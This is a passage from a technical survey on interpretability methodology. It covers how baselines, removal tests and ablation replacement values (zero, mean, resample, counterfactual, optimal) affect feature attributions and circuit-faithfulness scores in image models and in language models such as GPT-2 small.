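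An attribution can still do better on a test when it uses the same absent state as the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four absent states and tested them with the same four, using both the difference and deletion alone. In six of the eight comparisons, the Shapley values that shared the test's absent state did best. The advantage was modest. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched ones 0.40. The best method that did not remove features, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer), scored 0.35.

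Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of absent state does not dominate the results. However, in their deletion test with a diffusion model, the weakest Shapley values had a gain over random of 0.20, compared with 0.21 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses the same difference under the name DiffID. In its main comparison on ImageNet with the network ResNet18, ordinary integrated gradients had an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097, so its DiffID was 0.159. The earlier figures for integrated gradients with three different baselines come from a separate run on 500 photographs, which also covered two other methods:

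| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a zero baseline, the paper's spectral method scores more than twice as high as ordinary integrated gradients. With a blurred baseline, the two score almost the same. With an average-colour baseline, the guided method, which chooses its path to avoid steep gradients, scores highest. The paper's main comparison uses a zero baseline for all three methods, which is the most favourable choice for the spectral method and the least favourable for the other two.

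Ordinary integrated gradients may do better with a blurred baseline because that baseline produces more faithful attributions, or only because it is closer to what the test puts in place of removed pixels. The paper doesn't specify what that replacement is, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. The paper argues that taking the difference cancels the biases that come from altering the images, but the linear example shows that this is only partly true.

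### Retraining after removal

When a network's output falls after a removal, the cause may be the loss of information or just the unfamiliar look of the picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the two with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image.
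2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods, training five networks each time to average out chance.

The new network is trained on images with replaced pixels, so such images are no longer outside its training distribution. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack. Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to test a ranking that puts the useless features first. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

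*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, removing half the pixels in the order given by its method cut a retrained network's accuracy to about 30%. This was lower than with any competing method.

A weakness of retraining, here as in Bardhan and colleagues' test on particle collisions, is that the new network may use different features from the network being explained. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only the first. A perfect attribution ranks the first column at the top, but when that column is removed, a retrained model can use the second instead, and its accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold until every redundant copy is removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information the top-ranked features contain that the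 others lack, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them.

The pattern of removed pixels can also carry information. If an attribution traces a bird precisely, removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and proposed ROAD, a test that needs no retraining and fills the gaps in a way designed to hide their outline.

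*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) nevertheless reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both tests. Leakage may be part of the reason, since removing a shapeless blob reveals little about what was there. A precise attribution could then score worse than a blurry one because its mask reveals more about what was removed.

### Dropping patches instead of filling them

A vision transformer can leave out patches, so testing it by removing patches requires no filler. Jain and colleagues used this to measure how much missingness bias, the distortion caused by filler, affects explanations and tests of them. They chose LIME, which switches patches on and off at random, fits a linear model to the resulting class scores, and uses that model's weights as attributions.

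For ResNet-50, LIME needs a colour for the patches it switches off. Jain and colleagues tried eight colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair. The explanations agreed little more than random ones. They then removed the top-ranked patches of four explanations and counted how often the network changed its prediction. The explanations came from:

- LIME on the network itself
- LIME on a network with the same architecture but a different random start
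- LIME on the other architecture (a vision transformer for ResNet-50, and the reverse)
- a random ranking

On ResNet-50, with blacked-out patches, all four explanations changed predictions at about the same rate. The black patches had such a strong effect that it hardly mattered which part of the picture they covered. On the vision transformer, with dropped patches, the network's own explanation changed predictions fastest, followed by its twin's. The other two had little effect.

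Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches missing at random. This made the four explanations distinguishable on ResNet-50 but changed little for the transformer. The transformer therefore seems to handle missing patches without special training, so a researcher can test the original network and avoid ROAR's main weakness.

The comparison still shares a flaw with the linear example. The transformer's own explanation and the test both relied on dropping patches, while the ResNet explanation relied on blacking them out. That the transformer's explanation did well shows that LIME predicts the effect of dropping patches well, but not that dropping them is the right definition of absence. The transformer's explanations also agree perfectly across colours only because dropping patches involves no colour.

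Dropping patches may not remove all of their information either. The remaining patches keep their original positions, so the network can in principle detect the outline of the gap, and a visible ear and tail still suggest a dog. Blücher and colleagues found that a vision transformer's confidence fell at nearly the same rate whether they dropped patches or filled them with a diffusion model, and that the internal activations were similar too. They count this in favour of diffusion models, but it could equally mean that the transformer infers some of the missing content. In that case, the objection about the snow might apply to dropped patches as well.

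The technique also works only for whole patches, so it can't test an attribution that distinguishes between pixels within a patch, and it can't be used with a convolutional network. For networks that need a filler, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) trains a small linear layer on the unchanged network's outputs to correct the bias. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced missingness bias about as well as methods that need more computation, and sometimes better. But the explanation then describes the network together with the added layer. Because that layer receives only the outputs, it can lower an inflated score for "maze" but can't recover evidence the network has already lost about the visible part of the picture.

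## Replacement values for an ablated component

Unlike a dropped patch, an ablated component always needs a replacement value, and at least seven kinds are in use.

Let a(x) be the component's activation on the input x, and let f(x; r) be the model's output when a researcher sets the component to r and changes nothing else. X and X′ are random prompts drawn independently from a task, which is a collection of prompts that test one skill. The loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's.

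Indirect-object identification is a much-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "John". In the table, π(x) is an altered version of the prompt x, and ε is random noise.

| Ablation | Replacement value r | What it removes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | everything the component contributes | nothing |
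| Mean | E[a(X′)] | whatever varies between inputs | the average contribution |
| Resample | a(X′) | information about x | information about another input |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | whatever differs between x and π(x) | whatever x and π(x) share |
| Counterfactual mean | E[a(π(X′))] | whatever varies between inputs | the average contribution on altered prompts |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε | fine distinctions, and more of them as the noise grows | a blurred version of a(x) |
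| Optimal | the constant r with the lowest E[L(f(X; r), f(X))] | information about x | the constant that suits the task best |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value does not depend on the input. Counterfactual ablation and Gaussian noise are partial, because their replacement values depend on the input.

For the indirect-object task, π replaces the names with random ones that are all different and keeps the rest of the wording, so nothing in the prompt singles out an answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual ablation for all scoring in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate a model's mechanisms. They cite the argument that this kind of ablation only sets a component to values the component really takes. They also warn that the altered prompt largely defines the task; if π replaces one name with a random name, the test becomes whether the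 model prefers the right name to a random one. Researchers must also design π for each new task, which may be impossible for broad behaviours.

Mean ablation needs no such design and remains common. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets every neuron outside a proposed circuit to its mean over a dataset. But a mean can still leak information about the input. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position in the prompt, but pool the late positions because the mean at the last position of the single longest prompt would otherwise be that prompt's own activation.

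### Why zero is rarely neutral

In a transformer, each attention head (a component that moves information between words) adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Setting a head's output to zero removes its contribution, but the later layers were trained on totals that include whatever the head adds on every input.

A shift like the one Kindermans and colleagues applied to images also changes the result of zero ablation. Suppose a component's output a is +1 or −1 equally often, and the network's output is 2a + 1, which is 3 or −1. A second network gives the same outputs if its component outputs a + 5 and its next layer computes 2(a + 5) − 9. Zero ablation changes the first network's output to 1, which gives a mean squared error of 4 relative to the original outputs. It changes the second network's output to −9, which gives a mean squared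 error of (144 + 64)/2 = 104. Mean ablation gives an error of 4 in both networks because the mean shifts with the activation.

Zero has a meaning in some networks. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever it is inactive. Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, trains later layers to treat zero as the output of a disabled component. But Li and Janson point out that retraining with dropout changes the model one wanted to explain and encourages many components to share the same work, which makes each harder to interpret.

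*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models designed to give zero "a privileged meaning" in the residual stream. The usual normalisation step subtracts the average of its inputs, which can make a zero nonzero, so the designers used a version that only rescales and leaves zeros unchanged. At many points in the network, they also kept only about the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero, so zero is the ordinary state of an unused component in these models.

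Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned "off-by-one" addition from examples in its prompt, answering 3 + 3 with 7. Ablating a group of attention heads reduced off-by-one accuracy to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, the mean, or values specific to each prompt. An effect this large can appear even with a crude replacement value, although accuracies of exactly 0% and 100% would also hide smaller differences between the three.

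### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the input x that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information. This can make the model treat x as another input x′, or it can contradict the information from the remaining components, so that the model behaves in a way it never did on any training input.

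Replacing a component's activation can remove information or insert wrong information, and the resulting losses can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and always gives the correct label probability 1. If the component's information is removed and the classifier gives each label probability ½, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label probability 1, and the loss is infinite.

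A researcher who wants to know how much the model depends on a component's information is interested in deletion. Spoofing inflates the answer.

### Two toy networks

Neither resampling nor mean ablation is milder in general, even though resampling uses values that really occur and the mean avoids extremes. In both networks below, a is +1 or −1 equally often, and the loss is squared error.

The square network outputs a², which is always 1 because a is either +1 or −1. The mean of a is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0, giving an error of 1. Resampling replaces a with +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1 and the error is 0.

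The product network outputs a·b, where a is 1 or −1 with equal probability and b, the activation of another component, always equals a. The output is therefore always 1. Mean ablation sets a to 0, which changes the output to 0 and gives a squared error of 1. Resampling draws a new value for a and leaves b unchanged. Half the time the signs agree and the error is 0. Otherwise, the output is −1 and the squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4, so the average squared error is 2.

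| Network | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Square, a² | 1 | 0 |
| Product, a·b | 1 | 2 |

These two networks show both kinds of spoofed value. In the square network, the mean is a value that a never takes. In the product network, resampling replaces a with a value that is ordinary on its own but inconsistent with the value of b.

Let g(r) be the expected loss when the replacement value is the constant r. Mean ablation gives a loss of g at the mean of a, and resampling gives the average of g over the values that a takes. If g is convex (bowl-shaped), its value at the mean can't exceed its average, so mean ablation does no more damage than resampling. This holds in the product network, where g(r) = r² + 1, but the square network has g(r) = (r² − 1)², which isn't convex because it has a local maximum at 0, the mean of a.

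### The least damaging constant

Optimal ablation uses the constant r* at which g is lowest. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can do less damage:

1. Let R be any replacement value, fixed or random, that is independent of the input X.
2. Knowing that R has a particular value r tells us nothing about X, so the expected loss in that case is g(r).
3. The expected loss overall is therefore the average of g(R).
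4. Since g(r) is at least g(r*) for every r, the average is at least g(r*) too.

In the square network, r* is +1 or −1 and the loss is 0, while in the product network r* is 0 and the loss is 1. The proof needs the independence in step 1 because a partial ablation can achieve a lower loss by removing less. For example, adding Gaussian noise with a tiny variance barely raises the loss.

Mean ablation is optimal in the special case where the loss is squared error, the output is linear in the activation, and the coefficients of that linear function are independent of the activation. If the coefficients depend on the activation, another constant can do better. Suppose a and b in the product network are both 0 or both 2, equally often, so that the output is 0 or 4. Replacing a with its mean of 1 gives a mean squared error of 2. Replacing it with 2 gives no error, because a affects the output only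 when b is 2, and then a is also 2.

There is no formula for r* in real networks, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. The loss they measure is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum.

If replacing a component with the best constant removes all its information about the input, any further increase in loss under another total ablation must come from something other than deletion. Li and Janson attribute all of this further increase to spoofing. On this account, spoofing causes half of the loss increase of 2 in the product network.

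The remaining 1 arises because b still varies and no constant value of a can cancel its sign. It isn't purely lost information, since the product network outputs 1 on every input and predicting that output requires no knowledge of the input. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing can survive, for example when every possible value of a component conveys something definite about the input.

### Single components in GPT-2 small

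Li and Janson tested the methods on the indirect-object task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, one at a time. They measured loss as the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, so the full model's loss is zero and the loss gap equals the ablated model's loss.

| Ablation | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
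|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is no larger than the gaps from the other total ablations, but it doesn't guarantee a difference this large. For the median component, Li and Janson's reasoning implies that spoofing causes nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

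A low number doesn't show that optimal ablation ranks the components correctly. Its rank correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, since Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier measure of deletion where a good π exists. But this evidence depends on how good that measure is, and it comes from one small model and one task. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the mean gaps differ by a factor of more than eight, so some components must look far more important under counterfactual ablation.

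The replacement value also affects where researchers think a model stores facts. An earlier method, which Li and Janson describe, corrupts words such as "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt with Gaussian noise, then restores one part of the network at a time to see which part brings back the answer "Paris". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the word embeddings. On a larger version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while optimal constants lowered it to 8.7%.

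Restoring a window of five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise, but 42.6% with optimal constants when the window covered layers 30 to 34. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and only 1.7% with optimal constants. Recovery was therefore concentrated in a few layers with optimal constants, whereas noise spread small effects over many. Li and Janson chose the constants to minimise the shortfall left after restoration, so the 42.6% is a best case, but this choice less easily explains the low figures for the middle layers.

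### Is the optimal constant canonical?

Li and Janson call optimal ablation "in a certain sense" a canonical choice. They derive it by asking what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on the task without the component. Given that question, a task and a loss, the smallest possible loss gap is unique. In an appendix, they say more cautiously that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is canonical.

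The best constant need not be unique. In the square network, for example, both +1 and −1 are optimal. It also depends on the loss and the task. For a model that outputs a, where a is +1 on three quarters of the prompts and −1 on the rest, the best constant is the mean, 0.5, under squared error and the median, 1, under absolute error. If both values were equally common in the task, the best constant under squared error would be 0.

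Researchers also have to choose what to measure the loss against. Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the full model's predictions, so the loss gap can't be negative. If they measured loss against the correct answers, removing a component could improve performance, and its importance would then be negative.

A more serious problem is that a constant can carry information about the task even if it carries none about the individual input. Suppose a component signals that a text is in French, and every prompt in the task is in French. The component has the same activation each time, so a constant reproduces it perfectly and the optimal loss gap is zero, even if the model would fail without the signal. Mean and resample ablation miss this dependence for the same reason. Zero ablation would reveal it, but the measured effect would also include any damage caused by the zero value itself.

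Optimal ablation can go further than the other two, because gradient descent may find a value that the component never produces and that pushes the model towards good answers. Results on circuits partly support this worry. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ablated everything outside a well-known circuit for the indirect-object task, on prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. With optimal constants, the circuit reproduced only 10.0% of these errors and, since there were only two names to choose from, chose the right name on the other 90.0%. It reproduced 15.2% of the errors with means and 40.6% with resampling. But for two of the four circuits they tested on this task, optimal constants reproduced slightly more errors than means did.

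The method also requires a lot of compute, and Mueller and colleagues found it too slow for their larger models. In their benchmark, circuits found with optimal constants scored about the same as those found with means. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice among zero, mean and resample ablation may change which circuit a search recovers.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) consider the worst case instead of the best. They split the weights of a small language model into many simple parts, and train the split so that only a few parts matter on any one input. The output should then stay nearly the same when the other parts are fully or partly removed in any combination, including those an adversary picks to do the most damage.

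The two standards give opposite results for the square network. Replacing the component with the best constant adds no loss, so the component seems dispensable. But an adversary could raise the loss to 1 by shrinking a from ±1 to 0. Both results are correct, because the output depends on the size of a but not on its sign. Optimal ablation can show that a component's information is dispensable, which is weaker than showing that the computation ignores the component.

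### When out-of-distribution activations matter

Li and Janson doubt that interventions can be made to keep a network's activations within their normal distribution. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Li and Janson also think that requiring this would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. It would rule out unusual values that are harmless because later layers treat them like the original, and it would allow normal values that make the model treat x as x′.

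Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use geometry to show how ordinary values can combine into an unusual activation. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, √2 from the origin. They prove that enough such swaps will produce a point outside any natural region except a box aligned with the axes. In trained networks, they found that three common kinds of intervention each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from one another.

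Such a divergence is harmless to many claims if nothing later in the network responds to it. If the next layer depends only on h₁ + h₂, adding 3 to h₁ and subtracting 3 from h₂ changes nothing that follows. That change would still undermine a claim about how the layer uses h₁ alone. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude, and Grant and colleagues doubt that one list of harmless cases could work for every claim.

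The harmful cases, which they call pernicious, involve parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. Their example has three units that read a four-number activation h:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' mean activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

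| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but for (0, 0, 1, 0) it works entirely through u₃, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the score would conclude that the added direction is how the network represents class A.

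Grant and colleagues suggest checking this by moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of genuine class-A activations. The score then falls to 0, which they take as confirmation that the success was spurious. The fall doesn't confirm that here, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which itself scores 0. The check would therefore also reject the change to (0, 0, 1, 1), even though that change works through u₁ just as a natural class-A input does. The example also shows how badly mean ablation can fail, since the network doesn't classify the average class-A activation as class A.

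An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues therefore propose reducing divergence in general, with a penalty that pulls altered activations towards natural ones that should mean the same thing. On artificial data, the penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't single out harmful divergence, and they leave open how to recognise it.

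### Detecting the harmful cases

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), with b set just above the highest value that u·x reaches on any test prompt. The unit outputs zero on all of these prompts, so the model's answers don't change, but an intervention can activate it. Switching the pathway off again shows whether a successful intervention depended on it.

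Liu and Chen scored detectors by the chance that a harmful success receives a higher alarm than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. An obvious detector measures how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, and they never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Successes that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

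This counts against rules based on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a replaced activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the normal spread, exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the effect on the model is at least a tenth of the original score difference, and harmless otherwise. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance did better than the other distances on some models and worse than guessing on others. The threshold is also very low for an activation made of many numbers. With 64 numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution, the typical distance is about 8, so the rule would flag ordinary activations. Nor does a large effect show that the divergence is pernicious, since replacing an important component should have a large effect.

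Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Record the range of each later neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears.

The detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check, because the detector is designed to detect exactly this kind of activity. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also compares combinations of neurons raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but remained at chance on the pronoun task for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the largest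 models.

In unmodified models, the detector flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions as relying heavily on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring only about pathways the detector can identify. On planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of harmful successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their activity was unnatural.

The risk seems greatest when an optimiser chooses the intervention. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that swapping activations along it changes the answer as the experimenter predicts. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task went through the planted pathway. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, they barred the search from using the direction it normally finds and the main direction of variation.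 It still succeeded on 154 prompts in a task about singular and plural verbs, and 49 of those successes relied on out-of-range activity. They call these 49 candidates because the model's true mechanism is unknown.

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use, but think this is unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, which is meant to preserve an answer rather than change it. However, it finds its constant by gradient descent with no penalty for unnatural activity. In GPT-2 small, adding such a penalty to distributed alignment search cut the share of successes that went through out-of-range pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. One could fit ablation constants with a similar penalty, but they would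 no longer be guaranteed to do the least damage.

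## How the replacement value changes the circuit that is found

Ablating one component shows how much a model depends on it. To explain how a model performs a whole task, researchers look for a circuit, the small set of components and connections that carries out the task. Finding and testing a circuit both involve ablating most of the network at once, so the replacement value affects the result even more than it does when a single component is ablated.

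We can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each component receives what all earlier ones added to the residual stream, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, a small 12-layer language model. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of them.

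ACDC, an automated search method, finds a circuit by elimination:

1. Start with the whole graph and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace the activation that an edge carries, and measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's.
3. If the output moves by less than a set threshold, leave the edge ablated. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Call the remaining edges the circuit.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, a researcher then ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the model's behaviour remains, much as an insertion test does for an input. The replacement value therefore affects both which edges the search keeps and the circuit's faithfulness score.

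The replacement value can change which circuit is found, even in a network with only two components. Suppose the output is c + v, where c is always 10 and v is +1 or −1 equally often, and the circuit may contain only one component. The table gives the mean squared error after ablating the other one.

| Circuit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| c only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| v only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

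The better circuit under zero ablation is c, which supplies most of the output, but under mean or resampling ablation it is v, which supplies everything that differs between inputs.

Faster searches estimate the effect of each ablation from gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses one that applies integrated gradients along the line between an altered prompt and the original. The altered prompt is the baseline, so a component with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, just as a pixel does when it matches its baseline.

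### The zero point of a faithfulness score

Some studies report faithfulness as a share of the distance between a fully ablated model and the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses this formula, where each term is an average over prompts:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model).

The fully ablated model runs entirely on replacement values, so they also set the zero of the scale. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, gives an example of a model that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. With mean activations as the replacement values, the fully ablated model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations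 carried a wrong answer.

Suppose the full model is always right and a circuit is right half the time. The circuit's faithfulness is then (½ − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = 25% with mean ablation and (½ − 0)/(1 − 0) = 50% with resample ablation.

### The indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues showed how sensitive these scores are by retesting well-known circuits. Their main case was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers had found by hand. The circuit's score is the share of the model's logit difference that it recovers. The logit difference is the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

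The discoverers reported 87%. They had ablated nodes outside the circuit, using means from prompts with three unrelated names, with about seven prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | lower for nodes (p = 0.00001); no significant difference for edges |
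| Compute the means from more prompts | higher with each increase |
| Average each prompt's percentage, instead of dividing the average logit differences | substantially higher |

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and kept to the word positions the discoverers had specified, the median score was well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it also fails to match the model. A score below 0% means the circuit favors the wrong name. The result is worrying because this test comes closest to the discoverers' own hypothesis. Miller and colleagues suggest that the discoverers would have had much less confidence in the circuit had they seen such scores, and might have included different edges.

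A circuit's score depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Some real prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit with an average near 100% may still describe individual prompts badly.

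None of this shows that the 87% was a mistake. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, and they see no clearly correct answer for many of the choices.

### What the search keeps

Errors in scoring would matter less if every search found the same circuit. Miller and colleagues tested whether this happens in Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program instead of training. Anyone can read the program to check which edges it needs.

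One of these models outputs, at each position in a string, the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its edges only to carry the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the search can drop the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the search must keep the edge.

An earlier study graded three search methods based on resampling against the edges needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

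Zero ablation also keeps more of a trained model. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) removed components from GPT-2 small one at a time, keeping only those whose removal changed its predictions too much. The model's task was completing acronyms, such as CEO for "Chief Executive Officer". When they replaced components with zeros, they could remove at most about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. Using mean values instead let them remove 33% and keep 100% accuracy, with just two attention heads and all the feed-forward blocks remaining. They suggest that zeros give later components out-of-distribution inputs, which makes more components seem necessary.

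Using the mean is easier to defend here than in most circuit research, because the aim was a smaller working model. The smaller model can store the mean as a constant and add it to the residual stream, so accuracy is a fair test of this choice. But accuracy doesn't make the smaller model a better account of the original. The two-head version contained only 20% of the heads that an earlier manual study had identified for acronyms. One reason, according to García-Carrasco and colleagues, is that a head can look important under resampling and still be replaceable by its mean.

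Li and Janson also optimized the constants during the circuit search. ACDC can't do this efficiently, because the best constants change with every edge it removes. Their method learns which edges to keep while adjusting the constants. On the indirect-object task, the resulting 1,000-edge circuit had a loss 32% lower than one found with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than one found with means, and 88% lower than one found with resampling. As with single components, the advantages over means and resampling were guaranteed in advance, but the advantage over counterfactual ablation was not.

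### Verdicts that reverse

Li and Janson also found that circuits people had identified by hand came closer to optimal with optimal constants than with the other replacement values. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual indirect-object circuit. With the other replacement values, the search found circuits with fewer edges and losses 84–85% lower. On a second task, which asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, the corresponding reductions in loss were 42% and 70–84%.

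Li and Janson trust the manual circuits, because people chose them with a detailed understanding of the mechanism, and conclude that spoofing inflates the losses under the other methods. Another possible explanation is that optimal constants hide real differences between circuits, because they are fitted to each circuit and so give even a bad one the values that help it most.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues as showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, although Miller and colleagues' own conclusions concern scores and edges. The toolkit reports several checks instead of one score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about rankings, though of circuits rather than methods. It compares pairs of candidate circuits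 and counts how often the more faithful one does worse on held-out prompts. On the later-year task, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros, so choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than choosing at random. On another task, the rates were 4.5% with resampling, 9.9% with means and 18.2% with zeros. The errors often involved circuits that performed very differently, not just near ties.

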